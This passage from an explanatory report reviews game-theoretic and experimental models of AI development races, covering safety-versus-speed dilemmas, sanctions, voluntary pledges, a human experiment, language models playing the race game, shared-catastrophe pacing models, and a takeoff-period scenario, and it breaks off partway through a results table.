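In a short race, the prize is much larger than the round-by-round earnings. Suppose the prize, B, is 10,000 and safe developers need W = 100 rounds to finish. Two safe developers each get half the prize, or 50 per round, plus 1 per round from the market. An unsafe developer racing a safe one gets the whole prize in two thirds of the time, or 150 per round, plus 2.4. Two unsafe developers each get 75 per round, plus 2. The risk of a setback then scales down the unsafe earnings.

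| Setback risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 61.6 | 121.9 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 30.8 | 61.0 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 7.7 | 15.2 | 0.6 |

At a risk of 20 percent, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones. At 60 percent, two unsafe developers earn much less than two safe ones, but each still does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 90 percent, a developer with a safe rival does better by being safe too.

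Two boundaries separate these cases when the prize is large. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if 1 is greater than s(1 − p), which gives

p > 1 − 1/s

Safety spreads more easily than unsafe development if safe developers earn more when the population is evenly divided. An unsafe developer then wins a whole prize from each safe rival and half a prize from each unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half a prize from each safe rival and nothing from the others. That is three halves against one half, and the unsafe developer also wins s times as fast. Safety therefore spreads if 1 is greater than 3s(1 − p), or

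p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For a speed advantage of s = 1.5, the boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Including the round-by-round earnings barely moves them, to 34 and 77.5 percent. Han and colleagues call the region below 33 percent the innovation zone, because speed spreads there and also earns developers more. The compliance zone is above 78 percent, where safety spreads and earns more. The dilemma zone lies between them, where unsafe development spreads although every developer would earn more if all were safe. A larger speed advantage raises both boundaries, to 67 and 89 percent at s = 3.

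Adding competitors widens the dilemma zone. With N teams in each race, the lower boundary stays where it was, while the upper one becomes

p > 1 − 1/(N·H·s)

where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For five teams and s = 1.5, that is 94 percent. One unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

Matching the rival doesn't help in a short race. Han and colleagues' model includes developers that start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. This strategy protects cooperation in many repeated games, but in a short race a developer that falls half a step behind in the first round never catches up, and the rival wins the prize.

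### Tipping points

Imitation can create a reinforcing loop because safe developers earn more on average as they become more common. A safe developer earns 51 against another safe developer and almost nothing against an unsafe one. At a setback risk of 90 percent, safe developers earn more on average than unsafe ones once they make up 17 percent of the population. Above that share, imitation produces more safe developers, which raises their average earnings further, while below it imitation drives them out. At a risk of 70 percent, the tipping point rises to 81 percent. If the risk is below about 67 percent, there is no tipping point because unsafe developers earn more at any mix.

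Even in the compliance zone, an industry that starts out unsafe can stay unsafe for a long time, because it changes only when enough developers happen to switch together. A temporary rule or subsidy could have a lasting effect in this zone, since the government could withdraw it once the share of safe developers had passed the tipping point. In most of the dilemma zone, that share would start to fall as soon as the rule or subsidy ended.

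### Better for whom?

The claim that speed is sometimes better for everyone depends on measuring welfare as developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to users and the public. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a setback also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings. This made little difference in short races, because a safe developer that has lost to an unsafe one has almost no earnings left to destroy. Including disasters that hurt people outside the race would matter much more, and would shrink the innovation zone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* criticises existing race models for leaving out users' behaviour, institutional incentives and social pressure, which can all affect how developers design their models and what they disclose.

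The model also measures earnings per round. Two unsafe developers split the same prize as two safe ones, but they get it in 67 rounds instead of 100, so it counts for one and a half times as much. That makes sense if they can use the 33 rounds saved for another equally profitable race. If only total earnings from this race mattered, two safe developers would get 5,100 each and two unsafe ones 5,133 before any setback. Safety would then be better for both at any risk above 0.65 percent, and the innovation zone would almost disappear.

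### Long races

If the race takes a million rounds, the prize adds only about a hundredth of a unit per round, so developers earn mainly from the market and gain little from winning the race. Always-safe developers spread when the setback risk is above 64 percent, compared with 78 percent in the short race. Developers that start safe and then match their rival spread at any risk above 25 percent. But two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones only when the risk is above 50 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, caution spreads even though developers would earn more by taking risks, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range.

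This reversal arises partly because the model leaves setback risk out of the matching developers' payoff against an unsafe rival, even though they too play unsafe from the second round on. If they ran the same risk as the rival, they would spread only when that risk was above 50 percent, which is also the threshold above which safety is better for both.

Detection can also make developers too cautious by the model's measure. Suppose customers have a 50 percent chance each round of discovering that a product is unsafe and refusing to use it. Always-safe developers then spread however small the risk of a setback, even though two unsafe developers would still earn more than two safe ones when that risk is below 33 percent. Han and colleagues infer that less monitoring can raise welfare here. Their inference again leaves out how monitoring benefits customers.

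Today's frontier labs have features of both races. They earn revenue from each model they release, as in a long race, but many also expect a very large prize fairly soon. The relevant comparison in the model is between the prize per round (B/W) and the market per round (b). A lab that came to believe transformative AI was two years away instead of twenty would move from something like the long race towards the short one, even if its current revenue stayed the same.

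### Networks and unequal developers

In the basic model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* instead places developers on networks, where they race against and imitate only their neighbours. The results hardly change on a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours. But on scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a handful of hubs have very many, safe development in short races survives over a much wider range of risks, although part of the dilemma zone remains.

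The payoffs may explain this. A hub competes in many races at once, so its total earnings are high and its neighbours copy it. At a setback risk of 50 percent, when a safe neighbour copies an unsafe hub, the hub's earnings from that neighbour fall from about 76 to about 38. When an unsafe neighbour copies a safe hub, the hub's earnings from that neighbour rise from almost nothing to 51.

Hubs have even more influence when they are committed to staying safe. In simulations of short races, making the most connected developers permanently safe reduces unsafe play sharply when the risk of a setback is 50 percent, but only gradually when it is 10 percent, where speed earns developers more. In long races, making the largest hub in a population of 1,000 permanently safe usually turns the whole population safe, whether or not that raises earnings.

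If smaller AI companies copy whoever is biggest, this would suggest concentrating regulation on the few companies that others imitate. Hubs matter much less if smaller companies copy whoever earns the most per market, because the benefit of hubs nearly vanishes when the simulations divide each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours.

### Sanctions, rewards and over-regulation

Developers can also act on each other directly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, add safe developers that punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, at some cost to their own speed. In practice this could mean reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate. If the punishment costs the punisher as much speed as it takes from the rival, punishers spread more easily than unsafe developers when

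p > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r)

where r is the number of rounds the slowed race lasts. (The published formula has 2Wr, but the preceding step gives 2W/r.) Without punishment, r is 67 and the boundary is the familiar 78 percent. If a safe developer gives up 0.75 of its speed to take 0.75 from an unsafe rival, the race lasts 132 rounds and the boundary falls to 67 percent. If each loses 1.5, both stop moving, nobody wins, and the boundary drops to 33 percent, which removes the dilemma zone altogether. Punishment can work even when it is this wasteful, because punishers hurt themselves only when they meet an unsafe rival and do well against each other.

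Punishment risks over-regulation, which here means suppressing unsafe development in the innovation zone. This happens when punishing slows the punisher a little and its rival a lot. If a safe developer gives up 0.3 of its speed to take 1 from an unsafe rival, it moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the safe developer wins the race. Safe development then spreads even when the risk is low, and average earnings fall.

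Rewards avoid this problem. A rewarding developer gives up some speed to help a safe rival go faster, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. Rewarders do better against unsafe developers than ordinary safe developers do, provided the help adds more speed than it takes away. But safe developers that accept help without giving any earn more than rewarders, so rewarders stay rare. They still matter because the population tends to move from unsafe development to rewarding, and then to ordinary safe development, before unsafe developers invade again. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe development at least as much as rewards do, except when rewards slow the giver a lot and are very effective. Han and colleagues therefore favour sanctions where the risk is clearly high, and rewards where the level of risk is unknown.

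Regulators of a new technology usually don't know how risky it is, so a rule that worked at any level of risk would be valuable. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes pledges. Before a race, each developer says whether it is willing to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both developers are willing. A developer that commits and then cuts safety is sanctioned by its partner or an outside institution. A developer that refuses to commit can cut safety without punishment, but a rival that was willing to commit will then cut safety too.

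That last condition matters because it stops a refuser from exploiting safe rivals. A developer deciding whether to refuse must therefore compare what two unsafe developers earn with what two safe ones earn. In the short race above, an honoured pledge brings 51, while refusing brings 30.8 at a 60 percent setback risk and 61.6 at 20 percent. Developers therefore choose safety in the dilemma zone and speed in the innovation zone, without a regulator having to know which zone they are in. In simulations by Han and colleagues, pledges reduce unsafe play in the dilemma zone more than punishment alone does.

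The pledge arrangement fails if cheating goes unnoticed or unpunished, since a developer can then pledge, attract safe partners and exploit them. It also differs from a unilateral promise, such as the pause pledge Anthropic dropped, which would have restrained the lab regardless of what its rivals did. Developers choose between safety and speed based on their own earnings, so pledges don't protect outsiders when two developers would both rather take the risk.

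### People in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han ran the model as an experiment with 471 people recruited online, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies, with the round payoffs in the first table above. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had advanced further won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had always played unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk of losing everything, depending on the treatment. One who had played unsafe half the time faced half that risk. The loser kept the round payoffs and faced no risk.

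Two players who always choose safe earn more than two who always choose unsafe if the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent. An evolutionary version of the game with strong imitation predicts 99 percent unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 98 percent at 60 percent and only 2 percent at 90 percent. From the second round on, participants instead chose unsafe 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time, respectively.

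Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions in advance. One was that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the difference was close to zero. The other was that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, would predict how they played, but these attitudes did not predict it.

The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after seeing how people behaved in the other two. Unsafe play was higher there by about a third of a standard deviation, which was statistically significant. However, this group took part later and its make-up was different: 69 percent were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. The difference in unsafe play is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for personal characteristics. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that raising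 a developer's private risk makes it more careful.

The opponent's behaviour mattered more. Participants' odds of choosing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe choice as after a safe one. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing unsafe to about 70 percent. Participants who began with an unsafe choice also tended to choose unsafe later, though this effect was smaller and less certain.

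The finding in the study's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is less secure. When both players had just played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate was just significant when the analysis included the participant's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.11). After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to be unsafe again. Unsafe play puts people ahead, so position in the race partly reflects earlier choices, and the analysis can't fully separate a reaction to being behind from a lasting preference for speed. Support for the claim still comes more from theory than from this experiment.

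Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model to the results. The model fits best when imitation is weak and random switching is fairly common. Under those conditions all strategies become similarly frequent, so the model predicts moderate amounts of unsafe play almost everywhere. The good fit therefore provides little support for the idea that people settle on whatever earns most.

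### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models. Humans chose it 56 percent of the time.

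People played in more varied ways than GPT-5-nano, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play that together covered 87 percent of the human and machine games. People used all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on the model's position in the race.

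Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Its overall rate of unsafe play suggests that it also mostly played safe at the middle level, where the evolutionary model predicts almost universal unsafe play. Claude's pattern is close to the best one for the pair. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who are always unsafe expect 61 units each, compared with 59 for two safe players. At 60 percent, the two unsafe players expect only 27.

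These results are not reliable evidence of the models' considered views on safety. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension of the game only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22 percent of tests. The instructions also had a large effect. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let such systems make competitive decisions, the wording of their instructions could matter more than the incentives in the race.

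Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. Neither model became steadily less safe as players were added, although the theory predicts that they would. GPT-5-nano's unsafe rate went from 16 to 27 and then 22 percent, and GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84 and 87 percent. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so this is a poor test of the theory.

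### From players to companies

A laboratory game can show that a set of incentives is enough to produce a behaviour. Most choices in Fernández Domingos and Han's game were unsafe, even though the participants had no grudge against each other and weren't unusually willing to take risks. The game can't show how much of this came from competition, because every participant had a rival. A comparison group working alone, with the same payoffs for speed, would have helped to measure the effect of competition.

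The stakes also differ, because a participant's setback harmed nobody else and losing the race removed the risk entirely. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, staying half a step behind an unsafe rival is the sensible strategy, since the rival bears all the danger. A lab that fears a catastrophe gains no such protection by coming second. Companies can also negotiate, hire lawyers and build reputations over years, while the participants could only choose between two buttons. These differences could make companies either safer or less safe than the participants.

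The experiment also didn't test the central mechanism of the evolutionary models, in which players copy whoever in the population is earning most. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done. Their behaviour supports the two-lab model with a positive b, in which labs match each other's moves, more than it supports imitation of success.

Companies would find it difficult to imitate a rival's safety decisions based on their results. A lab can see that a rival's revenue is growing, but it can't easily tell how much of the growth came from cutting safety tests and how much from better researchers or more chips. Imitation is more plausible among the many smaller companies that build AI products, which may adopt a leading lab's practices as a package because they can't judge each part separately.

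The boundary also depends on the number of developers. Han and colleagues' figure of 78 percent is for a large population. Applying their imitation rule to small groups that race in pairs, with the same payoffs, raises it to 84 percent for five developers and 90 percent for three. In a small group, an unsafe developer faces noticeably more safe rivals than a safe developer does, because no developer races itself. The unsafe developer also looks successful partly because it has made the others poorer. If a few labs judged themselves only against each other, unsafe development would spread at risks where a larger industry would have become safe.

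Chance plays a bigger part when there are few developers. If a practice has no effect on earnings, the probability that it spreads by luck from one developer to all the others is one divided by the number of developers. That is 1 percent among 100 developers and 20 percent among five. A handful of labs could therefore all adopt a safety practice, or all abandon one, without any change in its cost.

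## When a shared risk of disaster makes rivals slow down

In the evolutionary models, a developer that skips precautions mainly endangers itself. Frontier labs may instead face a shared risk, in which one lab's system causes a disaster that ruins them all. Each lab then has a selfish reason to care how fast the whole industry moves. This can create a balancing loop in which faster development raises the hazard, the higher hazard makes future profits less likely, and labs slow down because they have less to gain from speed. Whether the loop works depends on what each lab expects its rivals to do if it slows down.

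The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model this loop in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, written in September 2026 as several heads of AI companies were calling for pacing. In their model, investing in safety means going slower rather than spending money or adding staff.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. A firm's capability is its total past progress, and one unit is the progress it makes in a year of racing. The frontier is the higher of the two capabilities. A safety threshold, much like the "safety range" in Carlsmith's toy model, rises by g units a year. Neither firm can change g, which lies between 0 and 1. If g is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

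There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard λ that either stays constant or rises as the frontier moves further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because the systems the firms have already built stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ and a rival at A₂ earns profit at the rate

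exp(αA₁ − βA₂)

Here α is how fast a firm's profit grows when it races and its rival stands still, and β is how fast a racing rival reduces that profit. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance. Development costs nothing, so only the fear of disaster can make a firm slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, if the firms are tied at the moving threshold, they advance with it at speed g. If they are tied a little above it, they pause until it catches up. If one firm is behind, it races until it draws level, and the leader may slow down to let it.

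### The price of slowing down

Suppose both firms start level on the threshold, each earning 1 a year, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. Profits that grow at rate k, with a discount rate r and a hazard λ, are worth 1/(r + λ − k). If both firms race, profits grow at α − β and the firms face the hazard. If both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no hazard. The two values are

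both race: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing together. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10 a year, pacing is worthwhile once the hazard reaches 5 percent a year.

When the hazard rises with distance, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value. With these numbers and a discount rate of 15 percent, the effective hazard is 5 percent if the actual hazard starts at zero and grows by about 0.7 percentage points with each year of racing. Less patient firms have a lower effective hazard because they give less weight to the dangerous later years.

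A hazard of 5 percent a year means a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Two firms that care only about profit would accept a risk slightly below that. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted harm to society. Faster-growing profits make pacing harder to sustain. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, α − β would be 0.69 and the cutoff would be about 35 percent a year. In the model, growth continues forever, which is hardly possible at that rate.

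A firm loses more profit if it slows down alone. Suppose a leader on the threshold has a rival that will race whatever happens. By pacing, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth, while its rival's progress erodes its profits as fast as before. The leader therefore slows down only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, which is 15 percent a year when α = 0.30 and β = 0.20.

The table shows the value of each course of action as a multiple of the firm's current profit. The fourth column covers the case where the rival is too far behind to catch up.

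| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | 5 | Racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | 5 | Either |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 5 | Pacing |

### When either outcome is possible

At a hazard of 3 percent, pacing can't last. A firm that starts racing is guaranteed at least the payoff it would get if both firms raced, because its rival can't go faster than full speed.

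At 20 percent, a leader prefers to slow down even if its rival keeps racing. This also protects a firm that slows down first, because if two firms are level and one slows, the other takes the lead and then has its own reason to slow. A threat to keep racing no matter what is therefore not credible.

At 10 percent, each firm does best by racing if its rival will always race and by pacing if its rival will pace too. Speeds are therefore strategic complements, and both firms racing and both firms pacing are equilibria. A lab leader in this middle region would support a pause if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin*, another paper by Fudenberg and Koh, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause on that condition.

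Fudenberg and Koh give an example of such a choice for a firm that is on the threshold and slightly ahead. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 per unit of its current profit. If the firm instead paces until its rival catches up, it gets 0.3396 if the rival then races on and, by their formula, 0.370 if the rival paces too. The leader should therefore slow down if it sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will join in. The required chance is low because the lead is small, so the firm loses little if its rival races on.

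*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a lab that speeds up because it expects a race helps to start one. A lab can also be wrong to expect a race. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the US government to delay the atomic bomb while scientists checked whether it might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the US decision to continue partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

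Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment can't show whether a shared disaster makes rivals slow down, because each player's risk was private.

Firms can enforce pacing by threatening to race. Each firm paces as long as the other does, and both race forever once either stops pacing. The threat is credible in the middle region because a firm's best reply to a racing rival is to race too. The stakes may be large. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, racing labs get through a period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

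However, the agreement that firms prefer is not necessarily the safest one. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms in the middle region can sometimes earn more by taking turns racing ahead than by pacing. The numbers in the table meet the conditions for this at a hazard of 10 percent. Each firm profits from leading during its turn, and both accept some risk of disaster in return.

### Too far ahead to stop

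The balancing loop can fail if firms start slowing too late. Suppose two level firms have raced past the threshold for several years. If they pause, their profits stop growing and they stay exposed to the hazard until safety catches up. With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 10 percent, waiting is worth it only if it takes less than about 3.2 years. Because g is 0.5, that is also how long they can race past the threshold before both prefer to race forever. At a hazard of 20 percent, they would wait up to 5.2 years.

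A large lead is another obstacle to joint pacing. At 10 percent, a leader on the threshold will let its rival catch up only if the lead is less than about 2.7 years of full-speed work. With a longer lead, the benefits of joint pacing are too distant, so the leader keeps racing. Close rivals find it easiest to pace here because neither has much of a lead to give up, whereas in Armstrong's race with public capabilities they were the most dangerous.

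### Faster safety research

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it narrows the gap in growth between pacing and racing. With a constant hazard, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs in the example from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. A leader facing a 10 percent hazard would then slow down whatever its rival did.

But faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous. If the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can race, they pull away from it only slowly. This matters most when the hazard starts at zero and grows with distance from the threshold. Suppose each unit of capability above the threshold adds 1 percentage point to the yearly hazard. With the profit figures above and g at 0.5, only racing is an equilibrium. As g approaches 1, both pacing and racing are equilibria. Racing stops being an equilibrium only if each unit adds more than about 1.5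 points or g matches the firms' full speed.

Safety research can therefore make an agreement to pace worthwhile without leading firms to reach one. If the hazard instead jumps as soon as the frontier crosses the threshold, both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches 1. Fast enough safety progress then removes the racing equilibrium.

### Hidden progress

The model so far assumes that each firm can see its rival's speed. Fudenberg and Koh also study firms that see each other's models only after a fixed lag between development and release, which lets a firm race in secret for the length of the lag. If the lag is a year and g is 0.5, the firm gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead if both then race.

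The further the hazard is above the lower cutoff, the more secrecy is compatible with pacing. With the numbers in the table, pacing remains an equilibrium with a lag of up to three months at a hazard of 5.25 percent, one year at 6 percent and nearly six years at 10 percent. If profits, discounting and the hazard all ran ten times as fast, these lags would be a tenth as long. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag, but racing is also an equilibrium if there is any lag.

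Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outsiders, such as the evaluation group METR, track their unreleased AI models. Their analysis may understate the case for doing so, because it assumes that an AI model creates no risk until its release.

### A disaster too big to matter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that a larger shared disaster doesn't slow the race at all. Two players, such as the United States and China, decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment is irreversible and ends the game. It costs I and produces a benefit V with probability π. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each player D. In a winner-take-all race, the players expect

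first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

the other player: −(1 − π)D

Both expressions contain the same disaster term, so it cancels when a player compares deploying with letting its rival deploy. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is.

Suppose π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Deploying first is better than coming second when V is above 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". At V = 50, the player that deploys expects to lose 10 and the other expects to lose 40, while both would lose nothing if neither deployed. Doubling D widens the region by raising its upper boundary to 112.5, while the lower one stays at 12.5.

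Players end up in this region because each wants to deploy just before the other. If both planned to deploy when V reached 62.5, either could avoid coming second by deploying slightly earlier. Its rival would then want to deploy earlier still, and so on until the planned value of V fell to 12.5.

The two models differ mainly in what happens when a player holds back. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting can't prevent the disaster. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that both players get zero if neither deploys. At V = 50, a player loses 10 on average by deploying and 40q by waiting, so it waits if q is below 25 percent. If D doubles to 400, it loses 50 by deploying and 80q by waiting, so it waits if q is below 62.5 percent. A larger disaster therefore deters deployment unless the rival is certain to deploy. Tan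 finds a similar effect in a nuclear standoff, where waiting preserves the peace and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and respond, so one firm's restraint can change what the other does. Tan's players can't respond this way because the first deployment decides the outcome. Which model fits better depends on whether advanced AI arrives through a series of releases that rivals can respond to or through one decisive step.

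The models also predict different responses to accidents. In Tan's model, a serious but survivable accident may convince players that D is larger, but that belief doesn't slow them unless the accident also leads to new liability or profit-sharing rules. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning that the hazard is 10 percent rather than 3 percent makes pacing possible, though firms may still race.

The risk of an accident could even speed up Tan's race if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. A player that believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and that its rival's has a 70 percent chance, gains an extra D × 0.10 by going first. With D at 200, this "saviour premium" is 20, which is more than the cost of deployment, and it grows with D. Tan's example of this motive is Elon Musk founding xAI as a corrective to OpenAI and Google. The firms in Fudenberg and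 Koh's model don't have this motive, because the hazard they face depends on how advanced the frontier is, not on which firm leads.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In the example, giving the second-place player 44 percent of the benefit would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two players together. A private penalty of 2D, twice the cost of global ruin, for the player that deploys an unsafe system would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much collateral, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help.

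### When transparency helps

Openness makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, yet Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other's capabilities or their own. The two findings concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong's model, the information is about how capable the teams are, and each team chooses only once, so it can't react to its rivals' moves. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see how fast their rivals are moving and respond, so a firm has less to gain from speeding up if it knows others will notice. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

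The effect of transparency may also change as a race goes on. Tan argues that reliable monitoring slows a race while the rival is years from deployment, because the leader can safely take its time. Near the end, the player behind may learn from the same monitoring that its rival is about to win, and may rush out an unsafe system. This fits Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in decisive races. Transparency should therefore help most while rivals still have time to respond to each other.

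Distrust complicates this, because a firm may see clearly what its rival is doing and still doubt that it will ever stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. In one example, the hazard is very high and there is only a one-in-twelve chance that the rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes three years on average, two willing firms can both stop immediately, without knowing whether the other has. If it takes one year, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because quicker news makes it more attractive to keep racing until the rival has visibly stopped, and so neither firm goes first. At six months, a rival's response comes soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make two distrustful labs less safe, while a large one could make them safer.

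### Labs that the shared risk may not restrain

The balancing loop is weaker if one lab thinks the risk is small. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model agree on the hazard, but suppose one lab puts it at 20 percent a year and the other at 2 percent. The optimistic lab races whatever its rival does. If the two are level, the worried lab would lose profit by slowing down without making the world safer, because the optimistic lab would keep advancing the frontier. So the worried lab races too. It would slow down only if it were ahead, and only until the optimistic lab caught up. Evidence of greater danger could change this only if it persuaded the optimistic lab.

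The other difficult case is a lab that sees a rival's victory as no better than a disaster. Ordinary commercial rivalry doesn't create this difficulty. If a rival's progress takes away nearly as much profit as a firm's own progress adds, the firms gain little by racing each other, so pacing becomes worthwhile at a lower hazard. Raising β from 0.20 to 0.28 in the example lowers the lower cutoff from 5 percent to 1 percent and leaves the upper one at 15 percent.

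A lab that considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster needs more reassurance before it will wait. In Tan's example with V = 50, suppose such a lab values both outcomes at −200. Its expected loss is 200q if it waits and 10 if it deploys, so it waits only if it is at least 95 percent sure that its rival will hold back. An ordinary player needs to be only 75 percent sure. As D grows, the ordinary player needs less reassurance, but the first lab always needs to be more than 80 percent sure, because it would rather take the 20 percent chance that its own system causes a disaster than accept a higher chance that its rival wins.

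## How much of the race comes from the prize

A lab may move faster than is good for the industry because it wants to win the prize before its rivals do, or because it bears only part of the risk that its speed creates. Sharing the winner's profits would weaken the first cause, and making labs pay for the risk they impose on others would weaken the second. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much each cause would contribute to the excess speed in a scenario with three racing labs.

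### Compute, knowledge and hazard

The scenario covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Most of the main inputs come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. As in Gan's study of a single lab, 50 percent of compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and total compute doubles every six months.

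Quadrupling the compute for capability research doubles its speed. Research also speeds up as models improve, becoming ten times as fast by the end of the period for the same compute. Safety knowledge, S, builds up over time. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. The hazard at any moment is

λ = (h + k·v)·e^(−S)

where v is the speed at which capability rises. The term h is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, which accrues every month, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger model. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts every later hazard by 64 percent.

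Slowing down therefore lets a lab reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also exposes the lab for longer to the danger of the models it already has.

### The value of a month

Gan defines the value of a month as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard H, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent risk corresponds to an H of 1.39. At full speed, another month of delay removes about 0.108 from H through extra knowledge and adds about 0.026 through longer exposure. The net value is roughly 0.083, or 8.3 percent, which lowers the risk from 75 to about 73 percent.

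A lab accepts a delay only if the value of a month is at least as large as what the month costs it. Under a common rule, all the labs arrive later together and nobody loses ground. The only cost is waiting longer for the payoff, which Gan sets at r = 0.25 percent a month. A racing lab needs a better reason to wait. With N labs, it counts only one Nth of the hazard that its own speed adds, and each month of delay lowers its chance of winning. It slows down only if

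value of a month ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value at the end of the race. Gan sets π at one half and κ at 0.075. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other then has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

For three labs, the right-hand side is 0.25 percent for waiting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest, or 8.25 percent in total. That is 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both forces. (The 37 months are a calculation from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

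| | Required value of a month | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
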